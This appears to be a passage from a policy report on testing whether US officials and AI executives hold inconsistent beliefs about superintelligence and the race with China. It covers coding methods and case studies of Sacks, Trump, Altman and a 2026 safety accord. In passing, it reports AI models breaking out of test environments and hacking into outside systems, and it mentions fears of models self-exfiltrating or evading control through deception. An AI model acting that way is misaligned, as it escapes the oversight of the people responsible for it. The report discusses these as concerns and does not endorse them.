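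Finally, a second person codes the same remarks without seeing the first person's codes or knowing what the critic hopes to find. It helps to remove names and parties and to shuffle the remarks, so that the one about China doesn't sit next to the one about safety. (Famous speakers will be recognisable anyway, so the blinding is never perfect.)

The two coders' raw rate of agreement can overstate their reliability. If each marks 90 percent of remarks "unclear" and the rest "superintelligence", they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these coders agree on 88 percent of remarks, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is poor on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where the coders still disagree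 after discussion, the speaker should get the benefit of the doubt.

Here is a sheet for Ruth Calder, an invented senator, covering 2025.

| Date and forum | Prompt | Statement | AI level | Date implied | Policy supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January, hearing on data centres | None | "Our rival could have superintelligence by 2030, and whoever has it first gives the orders." | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Public money for data centres |
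| 9 April, trade dinner | "Should we loosen chip exports?" | "Yes. I want the whole world running on our chips." | Today's products | None | Looser export rules |
| 20 May, hearing on a testing bill | "What if a superintelligence escapes our control?" | "That's science fiction. Nobody alive today will see one." | Superintelligence | Many decades away | Against compulsory tests |
| 11 July, newspaper article | None | "Within five years a machine will out-think every general we have. It must be ours." | Superintelligence (second coder: unclear) | By mid-2030 | More power plants |
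| 2 October, television | "Should we pause AI?" | "If we pause, they won't." | Unclear | None | Against a pause |

In January Calder fears a rival's superintelligence, and in April she wants to sell chips to everyone. These policies may well conflict, but the April remark contains no forecast to compare with January's. The January and May forecasts do conflict, because they give dates decades apart for the same level of AI. She could have changed her mind between them, but the July article appears to return to the January forecast once the subject is the rival again. However, as the second coder points out, a machine could out-think generals at war without being superintelligent. The case against Calder therefore depends on one ambiguous sentence, and somebody should ask her what she meant by it before publishing.

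### What researchers have counted so far

Published studies of AI rhetoric mostly measure how common a way of talking is, not whether any one person talks consistently. The largest, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then searched those articles for words that signalled one of four "frames", or ways of presenting the subject. For the competition frame, these were words such as "Sputnik", "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

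Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four frames. Competition was the most common with 1,702 occurrences, compared with 688 for a world without work, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. Even the competition frame was therefore rare compared with ordinary business reporting, and much of its use may not have concerned countries. Google was the organisation that competition articles mentioned most, and the largest single source of the frame was PR Newswire, a distributor of press releases, with 380 uses.

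A keyword search also can't distinguish someone who promotes the race from someone who criticises it. *Mainframes*, an earlier study by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, handled this better. It covered a smaller set of more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, and recorded whether each one used the competition frame to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, but the share of motivation and criticism was growing. In the United States, the people who used the frame to motivate change came mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

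How broadly coders define the frame also matters. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which describes software for finding such frames automatically, counts a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook in speech-processing contests as AI competition. Someone could write that sentence without having any view about superintelligence.

Different methods also give different pictures of the same press. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) infers the lesson of each of 12,924 news stories published since 2022 in North America, the Middle East, China and India. North American stories emphasised caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. This is compatible with the earlier finding about competition, because the periods differ and a story about competition can still have caution as its lesson.

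In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. The method shows well how an idea passes from a witness to a senator. But Leach set out to find understandings that serve the industry and mentions no second coder, so another reader might have sorted the same passages differently. The themes also don't distinguish a senator who thinks AI is harmless from one who fears it but thinks a pause is impossible, and Leach quotes a senator who holds the second view.

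The closest thing to a consistency test is *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026. It used one AI model to search for the public statements of every member of Congress, and another to score each member on how seriously they take AGI, how much they fear for humanity's survival, and how much China drives their views. The project cost about $300. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and the model found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 others.

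The author lists 21 members as taking AGI seriously and describes seven of them as worried mainly or only about losing to China. The scores don't justify calling these seven selective believers. For some of them, the author notes only that they don't discuss the risk to humanity, which doesn't show that they deny it. The author also warns that the scores are noisy, and a commenter who works in politics adds that members can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The list is useful for deciding whose records to collect next.

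### Innocent explanations and how to test them

If a careful record still contains conflicting statements, several explanations would clear the speaker of selective belief, and each predicts something we can look for.

The speaker may have a market race in mind. In that case, the prizes they name should be customers, standards and exports, and their argument should still hold if superintelligence is a century away. Many statements about China fit this explanation. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China is pursuing a different approach to AI, and he told Transformer that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. The explanation fails if the same speaker says elsewhere that the loser can never recover after a certain point.

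Another possible explanation is that the speaker expects superintelligence to stay under control. At a safety hearing, someone with this view would accept that superintelligence could come soon, then explain why it will obey its operators. In May, Calder instead denied that it could come soon.

Others think that winning reduces the risk, because a careful country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the dangerous stage. They should be able to say how they would use the lead. If they support tests that take a few months when their country is a year ahead, their explanation is plausible. If they consider every lead too small to use, however large it is, safety probably isn't why they want one. Some people who fear AI also criticize the argument itself. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on LessWrong, considers the idea that American companies would be more careful or easier to reform, and says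 three more years before AGI would be worth more than a bet on it.

A speaker can believe the danger is entirely real and still vote against every proposal to slow down because they think restraint would fail. Support for limits that would bind everyone is a sign that a speaker holds this view. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Their position is coherent, but it would be harder to defend a speaker who calls restraint futile because a rival won't join and then objects when the rival offers to join.

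To check whether a speaker changed their mind, we can sort the coding sheet by date and then by subject. If all the long timelines fall on one side of some month and all the short ones on the other, the speaker probably changed their mind. If the timelines instead divide by subject, with short ones under "rival" and long ones under "safety", selective belief is more likely. Sometimes they divide both ways, as when the speaker discussed only China in the spring and only safety in the autumn. We then can't tell the two explanations apart until the speaker returns to the first subject.

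When a coalition appears inconsistent, coders should check whether any one person made both statements. Joint letters, party platforms and spokespeople's speeches often combine the views of people who disagree, so coders should record them under the organisation's name and not on its members' sheets.

### Arguing from an opponent's premises

People also argue from claims they don't accept to persuade people who do, which can easily look like inconsistency. In May 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, attacked the Trump administration for scrapping the "diffusion rule", which limited exports of AI chips according to the buyer's country. Mowshowitz thinks that building superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it would probably kill everyone or make humanity lose control of its future. Yet he complained that the government was throwing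 away the AI race, and said that if it prioritized winning, it should at least try to win.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that this was "a bizarre pair of claims to make". He asked why anyone would urge a government to compete harder if the world needs international cooperation.

Another commenter, who writes as orthonormal, defended Zvi by separating three claims:

- X: it is good for the United States to build superintelligence fast, before China does.
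- Y: there should be some diffusion rules that make it harder for China to catch up.
- Z: nobody should be building superintelligence soon.

On orthonormal's reading, Zvi rejects X, accepts Z, and thinks Y follows from Z. But he was writing for people who accept X and reject Y, so he tried to show them that Y also follows from X. If Y follows from both, people who disagree completely about superintelligence should support the same chip rules.

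The post partly supports orthonormal's defence. Zvi says outright that he disagrees with putting the race ahead of human survival, and he ends by addressing readers whose only goal is for America to beat China. But he also writes, as his own view rather than a borrowed premise, that he strongly wants America to lead in the most capable AI, including superintelligence, so the defence doesn't cover the whole post.

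Zvi uses one forecast throughout. He expects superintelligence soon and thinks it will determine the future, and from this he concludes both that building it now is dangerous and that it matters who leads. He adds that if superintelligence is not coming soon, AI is a far more ordinary technology and the race is no longer of existential importance. A selective believer would switch between these two forecasts depending on the question. Ngo's complaint still has some force as a point about strategy, because someone with consistent beliefs can still give a government advice that makes it better at racing, to everyone's detriment.

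Analysts can test this explanation on another speaker by checking for signs that the premise is assumed only for the sake of argument, such as "even if you only care about beating China", and then checking what the speaker tells supporters. Someone who presents the rival's superintelligence to donors as a fact can't later say they were only assuming it.

### Unequal standards of proof

A speaker can keep every forecast fixed and still treat the two dangers unequally by asking for much more evidence about one of them. Scott Alexander calls this an isolated demand for rigor. *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) starts from a passage by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step in the same river twice. If a man claimed Heraclitus's ox because it had changed since Heraclitus bought it, Heraclitus would soon find a practical sense in which it was the same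 ox. His doctrine would abolish property if it applied to everyone, but he could get rich by applying it only to other people's oxen.

In the AI debate, the equivalent is a senator who wants a laboratory demonstration before worrying about loss of control but accepts an anonymous briefing that a rival is two years from dominance. A campaigner can do the reverse by demanding leaked Chinese plans while accepting a thought experiment about an AI takeover. Andreessen asked for a testable hypothesis about extinction but not for one about Chinese dominance, which may be another example. Adding a column to the coding sheet for the evidence each speaker asked for or offered would reveal all three.

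Unequal standards can be fair when the claim held to the higher standard starts out less likely, or when acting on it by mistake would do more harm. The speaker should be able to give such a reason, and to accept the same reason when it counts against their own side.

### What an inconsistency does not refute

Even if the audit shows that Calder believes in superintelligence only when discussing the rival, the rival could still be dangerous and the testing bill could still be a bad one. Rejecting a claim because the person making it doesn't live up to it, or contradicts it elsewhere, is the *tu quoque* fallacy (Latin for "you too"). An example is dismissing a doctor's warning about smoking because the doctor smokes.

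Calder's January and May forecasts can't both be true. But the inconsistency doesn't show which one is false, so it isn't evidence against either the competition argument or the safety argument.

An audit can fairly change how much weight we give to the speaker's word. Colleagues who expected superintelligence by 2030 only because Calder said so no longer have a reason to expect it. If she had shown them figures on the rival's chip factories, those figures would be as good evidence as they were before the audit.

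### How audits go wrong

The 16 damning pairs at the start of this section illustrate the most common mistake, which is quoting conflicting remarks without saying how many remarks the critic read. A fair audit includes the totals. Reporting that "two of her 31 datable forecasts conflict with the rest" makes a much weaker charge than printing the same two quotations side by side.

It is almost as common to treat a group as if all its members held the same beliefs. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that many of the big players in AI governance want to believe two incompatible stories at once, one about runaway AI and one about a race with China. Its main corporate example is Anthropic, which wants to deny China advanced chips and, according to the article, signed the July letter calling for an international effort to pace AI. But the article also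 describes the signatories as 1,324 employees of AI companies. Anthropic supported the letter separately. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so the charge still partly holds, but the company may not share the employees' reasons.

A company could want to keep chips from China until China agrees to joint limits. Holding both positions would not be selective belief, since both rely on the same forecast. Whether China would cooperate with anyone on those terms is a separate question about diplomacy.

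The last mistake is to audit only one's opponents. Even a careful audit of ten senators who favour racing can't show that they are less consistent than other people unless ten safety advocates are audited in the same way. The comparison needs speakers from both camps, chosen by the same rule, and their statements should be coded by people who don't all share the critic's politics. The critic should be audited too, with the coding done by a friend who disagrees with them about AI. This is the easiest audit to do, since the critic already has access to their own old messages and posts.

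## Testing the record of US administrations, 2023 to 2026

Officials in one administration can disagree, so each official below gets a separate verdict: selective, consistent on a stated reading, or undetermined. News reports are more likely to include striking remarks than routine ones, so they probably make most politicians look more erratic than a complete record would. This is a reason to be cautious about calling anyone selective.

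### The Biden administration

In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer reports that the restrictions were motivated partly by worry about AGI and a belief that the first country to achieve it would gain irreversible dominance. The worry grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Three ideas that together form the strongest version of the competition argument became popular in Washington policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever achieved it first would dominate permanently.

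Anyone who accepts those ideas should also worry about safety, because if AGI arrives suddenly, there will be little time to find out whether people can control it. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order listed several dangers, including models that could evade human control through deception. The administration thus acted against a rival's AI and, less forcefully, against the risk of losing control of American systems.

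At least one person involved in the chip controls had worked on both safety and competition. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny. He had studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he worked for a national commission that warned about China's progress in AI.

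The evidence is stronger for the chip controls than for the safety order. Transformer connects the fear of AGI to the controls, but not to the order, which also dealt with problems that don't depend on AGI, such as fraud, discrimination and jobs. The order was also much less strict. Chinese companies lost access to the best chips, while American developers mostly had to file reports. A critic could say this shows that officials fully believed the forecast when dealing with China but only half believed it when regulating American companies, but the difference may instead reflect the limits of Biden's legal powers. Presidents have long had the power to block exports, while a compulsory licence for AI models would probably have needed a new law.

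The Biden administration was consistent if we read its policies as assuming that AGI might come soon and would be dangerous whether a rival controlled it or no one did. Internal papers could overturn this conclusion if they showed that officials treated AGI as close when drafting the chip rules but as remote when drafting the safety order.

### The Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. David Sacks, a technology investor and the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, defended the decision, saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks was objecting to limits that bind only one side, and that objection is equally strong whether superintelligence is five or fifty years away.

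The administration's own strategy, *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, followed in July. In its opening statement, Trump calls it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That sounds like lasting dominance, since a company or country that merely leads a market constantly faces challengers. However, the statement is about breakthroughs in several "fields", of which AI is the only one named, and it doesn't forecast AGI.

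The plan's proposals are more ordinary. According to Transformer, they include removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up government purchases of AI and spreading American technology abroad. A government could want all of these even if AI never got much better than it was in 2025. The plan is consistent if the race is for markets, standards and ordinary military strength. It would be harder to defend if the goal were dominance through superintelligence, because the administration would need to explain why such a powerful system calls for fewer rules.

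### David Sacks

Sacks posted his own forecast on 9 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduced it in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote, because they had assumed a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he saw the best models scoring about the same on tests, their makers repeatedly overtaking one another, and each model developing its own specialities. He added that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" and needed people to prompt them and check their work. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

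Five months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he warned that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws could cause America to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). As an example, he cited Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres.

Sacks's two remarks may be consistent, although they look like Senator Hale's habit of calling AGI overhyped when somebody raises safety and saying the race is in danger when somebody proposes a law. In the August post that dismissed AGI, Sacks also said twice that competition among American companies helps America win. Either he contradicted himself within about 600 words, or he meant a race that doesn't end in superintelligence.

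The second explanation fits Sacks's definition of winning, that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the chips, models and software that other products run on. A country can lose that contest without anyone building AGI, just as a phone maker can lose customers to a competitor whose phones are only slightly better or cheaper. State laws that slow American companies could plausibly cause such a loss. Sacks also gave advice about winning customers in August, when he noted that China had "gone all-in on open source", releasing models that anyone can download and adapt, and urged more American companies to compete there.

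If the leading developers keep overtaking each other, as Sacks forecasts, a Chinese lead would probably be temporary too. He can't call it permanent without giving up his reason for dismissing the doomers, and in these remarks he doesn't call it permanent. He worries about concentrated power, but the dystopia he considers most likely is an alliance between companies and the state that censors and controls people. In the post he applies that worry to the United States, citing content moderation on Twitter.

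Sacks is consistent on the market-race reading, though his case against the doomers is weaker than he makes it sound. Evidence against a rapid take-off doesn't show that people will keep control after a slow one, because a series of modest improvements could also end in systems that nobody can correct. His point about objectives described the models of August 2025, but in 2026 models broke out of test environments and entered outside systems. These are reasons to doubt his conclusion, but they don't show that he uses one forecast for China and another for safety.

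Sacks also wrote that the situation "could change", which suggests a future test. If one company's model pulled far ahead by improving itself, he should worry more about both a Chinese take-off and losing control of AI. If he accepted the risk of a Chinese take-off but still dismissed the risk of losing control without giving a separate reason, that would be evidence of selective belief. A private message describing Chinese superintelligence as irreversible, written while he was publicly calling AGI overhyped, would also count against him, although it might be evidence of lying rather than selective belief.

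### Whether chip policy fits

Chip export policy is a useful check on the market-race reading because selling and withholding chips both have drawbacks. A government should lean towards selling if it is competing for a market, and towards withholding if it is competing for lasting dominance.

Sacks argued for selling chips to China because, according to Transformer, he thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. For most of 2025 the administration moved toward his position. It scrapped the diffusion rule in May, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. These decisions fit a market race well. Under the dominance reading, the government would have been taking a share of the revenue from sales that helped China win.

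US policy fits Sacks's argument less well in November 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that on the 16th the government announced it would further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips. By Sacks's argument, this pushes Chinese companies towards Chinese chips.

It has several possible explanations that don't involve superintelligence. Advanced chips help armies with ordinary tasks such as analysing satellite images. The announcement also came three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, so it may have been a bargaining move. Or officials who fear Chinese AGI may have won an argument against officials who don't, in which case the policy would be incoherent even though each official's beliefs were consistent. The government's internal reasons for the November rule would help to decide between these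 explanations. If those reasons include the prospect of Chinese AGI within a few years, the administration can no longer defend its chip policy as part of a market race.

### Sriram Krishnan

Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and former partner at Andreessen's firm, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer quotes the remark without a date. The remark provides only half of what the test needs, because Krishnan rejects a forecast but doesn't say what China would gain by winning.

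The verdict for Krishnan is undetermined. If he shares Sacks's definition of winning, he is consistent for the same reason as Sacks. He probably does, since they worked on the same policy, but that isn't proof. A dated remark by Krishnan that the race is about market share would show that he is consistent. If he also warned, in a dated remark from about the same time, that China could reach AGI first and stay ahead permanently, selective belief would be the best explanation unless he could show that he had changed his mind.

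### Trump in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that America was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation and said that winning would help address the risks.

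Trump used stronger language on 14 September. In posts on his social network, Truth Social, he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026).

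Both replies are about controlling companies. A president with enough legal power can stop a company from doing something dangerous, provided the company can stop its own AI. Like Andreessen, Trump seems to think the danger comes from whoever owns the AI, while the people he was answering worry that the AI might not obey its owner.

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI "will be bigger than the industrial revolution". This is the closest he comes to a forecast, and it matches this report's definition of transformative AI almost exactly. In the same speech he repeated the hoax comparison, said "we have to be careful", and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) also reports that he announced American government documents would stop using the term "artificial intelligence", because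 he thought "artificial" made it "sound fake".

A week later he signed an executive order to that effect. The new name could mislead anyone auditing these speeches. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it includes programs that recommend films. The order's preamble claims that the newest systems "represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era", but it gives no date for machines that far exceed humans. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to change how people see the technology.

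A coder should therefore read "SI" in a federal statement after September 2026 as "AI" unless the speaker makes clear that they mean something more. Otherwise the change of name will look like a sudden shift to very short timelines across much of the government. The coder should also search for both names, since Giella found that the State and Energy Departments still use both.

### The Xi summit and the Accord

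Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next morning, Trump posted that Super Intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi described China's position differently, saying that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

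Despite Trump's post, US and Chinese officials had already been talking about safety, as Roytburg (2026) reported during the visit in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Late on 25 September, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained how serious an incident would have to be for the governments to use the channel. China also confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

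Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel in the talks before the summit. Transformer quotes him as writing earlier in 2026 that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. The two positions can be compatible, because his remark treats safety as dependent on American leadership, and a leading country can still want a channel to the country in second place. One could also read them as showing that he dismissed safety until he needed a deal with China. He names no level of AI in either case. His record is undetermined, but it leans towards consistent if he is read as believing that winning reduces the risk. It would count as selective if he denied a danger at home that he had treated as real in the talks with China.

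On 26 September, hours after the announcement, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He again called the fears a hoax and described them as an attempt to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". On working with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Al Jazeera reported these remarks in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A country can refuse to share technology and still agree to report accidents, just as the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline without sharing missile designs.

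Three days later six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models do what people intend, and watch for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical threats.
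- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of them.

Under the Accord, companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as several models had recently done. The Accord is voluntary, but its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", while Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

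The Accord contradicts only part of Trump's hoax remark. He can consistently want to prevent incidents that developers are able to correct and still think that an AI takeover won't happen. But on 14 September he also dismissed "all other things bad" as a hoax, which is inconsistent with asking companies to guard against AI-assisted chemical attacks.

### Trump's remarks from October to December

Trump acknowledged more danger in his later remarks. In mid-October the Russian state outlet RT reported, in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), that he had warned against letting AI become "too super". On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements". He then opposed "any form of robust regulation", as reported in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges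 risks* (2026).

On the same day, Trump met Xi again and told NBC they had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". The two statements are compatible if minimum guardrails fall short of robust regulation. That is hard to check because, according to BigGo Finance, Trump also said that he and Xi hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

On 4 December Trump returned to his joke about the new name. Giella reports that he said "Sometimes it might be too super" and thought people should be "a little bit careful with that".

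### Whether Trump's belief is selective

Trump mostly doesn't give different audiences different forecasts the way Hale did. On 13 September, at the United Nations, and again on 26 September, he said in the same appearance that AI is enormously important and that the predicted catastrophe isn't coming. The two claims are consistent if AI is extremely powerful but remains a tool.

"Whoever wins AI wins" leaves out what the winner gets, which might be wealth, trade and a better army, or permanent power over everyone else. These two possibilities fit different parts of the record.

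| Remark or act | If the prize is markets and ordinary military strength | If the prize is lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|
| "Bigger than the industrial revolution" | Fits | Fits, but falls short of saying it |
| Takeover is a "hoax" | Fits | Fits only if control is close to certain |
| Letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China | Fits | Hard to explain |
| Tighter chip limits in November 2026 | Needs another reason, such as military use or bargaining | Fits |
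| An incident channel with China | Fits | Fits |
| Refusing to share technology while ahead | Fits | Fits |

The first reading fits the evidence better, mainly because of the chip sales. Even on the second reading, his words aren't necessarily contradictory. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a conditional claim. It implies that P(dominance|rival first, S) is high but implies nothing about P(S), the chance that anybody builds superintelligence by 2030.

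Suppose we give his phrases generous numbers. Being first brings dominance 90 percent of the time, a country behind "by a lot" has a 10 percent chance of being first, and "hoax" means at most a 1 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence by 2030. If Trump puts superintelligence by 2030 at 10 percent, the chance of Chinese dominance is 0.9 percent, and he can put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, if somebody builds one, as high as 10 percent. If he puts superintelligence at 50 percent, the chance of Chinese dominance rises to 4.5 percent, but the chance of losing control given superintelligence can be no more than 2 percent. The more likely he thinks superintelligence is by 2030, the more confident he has to be that it can be controlled. He gives neither a date for superintelligence nor a reason for such confidence in any of these remarks.

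A separate test of Trump's claim that winning would help with the risks is whether he can say how he would use a lead to slow down at the dangerous stage. He says that America is far ahead and also that it won't slow down. He could reply that the dangerous stage hasn't come, or that voluntary audits are how he is using the lead. But he hasn't described any stage at which he *would* slow down, or said how large a lead he would need to do so. Until he does, he has given a reason to win but hasn't explained how winning would reduce the risk.

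The hoax remarks fall between 14 and 26 September, and the Accord and the "too super" and "bad elements" remarks came afterwards. He may have partly changed his mind, perhaps because of the hacking incidents or the talks with Xi. But he had acknowledged a need for regulation before the first hoax post, and he asked for care in the same speech as another hoax remark. He may simply exaggerate when he feels attacked, as he evidently did by Amodei. Either way, he varies in how much danger he admits, while his view of AI's importance stays about the same.

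Whether Trump's belief in transformative AI is selective remains undetermined. The record shows inconsistencies about risk, but not the switch in forecasts that selective belief requires. Most of it can be explained by reading him as seeing AI as a powerful and obedient tool. A reporter could learn more by asking him what China would have won if it won, and whether a Chinese superintelligence would obey the Chinese government. If he answered that China would rule the world for good, and later told another audience that machines so powerful are a fantasy, he would be doing what Hale did. If he answered that China would sell more AI than America and build better weapons, he would be consistent on the same reading as Sacks. He would also be consistent if he said that any superintelligence will obey whoever builds it, but he would then have to defend that claim about control.

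## Testing company statements and testimony to Congress

Technology executives sell the products whose future they forecast, so listeners tend to suspect them of selective belief more readily than they suspect politicians. Executives also leave a better record, because Congress publishes witnesses' full written statements and the same witness often returns a year or two later to discuss a different subject. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, testified on different subjects in 2023 and 2025.

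### Altman's two Senate hearings

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he wanted developers to obtain licences and pass tests before releasing such models. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that a US or global agency would issue the licences. He was vague when senators pressed him on his worst fear, but later in the hearing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), he proposed blocking models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", or copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. This would be loss of control if nobody could shut the copies down.

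Altman testified again in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he loosely defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching it during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He wanted "an American-led version of AI" to prevail over an authoritarian one, and wrote that the stakes could not be higher. Fortune (2025) reports that he also warned against ill-considered regulations that would slow American companies down. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether they needed help with standards from NIST, the federal standards agency. Three said yes, but Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's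 *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, rightly called this a notable shift in posture. It closely resembles the case of Senator Hale, who wanted speed when the subject was the rival but dismissed superintelligence when the subject was safety. Unlike Hale, Altman kept his forecast when he discussed safety. In the same short statement in which he asked for an American victory, he wrote that AGI's full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe" and that its capabilities would "create new risk areas".

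He did say much less about the danger. The escaping model of 2023 had become "new risk areas" by 2025, and people tend to judge a vaguely described event less likely than a detailed one. (The rival was no more vivid, to be fair. Altman never described what would happen if authoritarian AI prevailed.)

His policy also moved in a strange direction. If AGI is less than four years away, the case for licensing models that might escape should get stronger, unless something else has changed. Altman might have come to think that AGI would be easier to control than he had feared, that licences wouldn't work, or that delay had become riskier because the rival was closer. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was some evidence that the rival was closer, and Transformer recounts that it prompted fresh calls for deregulation. Altman gives none of these reasons in his written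 statement. He also can't easily say that he only ever wanted rules that bind everyone. DW quotes him telling senators in 2023 that the US should "lead here and do things first", though he went on to say in the same sentence that "to be effective we do need something global".

OpenAI's dates, at least, have been consistent. Altman recalls in his statement that his co-founder Greg Brockman told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. January 2029 is near the early end of that range.

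### OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan

OpenAI used the rivalry with China more heavily in its 2025 comments to the White House on the AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data. Otherwise, OpenAI warned, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI", a line that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke quote in The Wire China.

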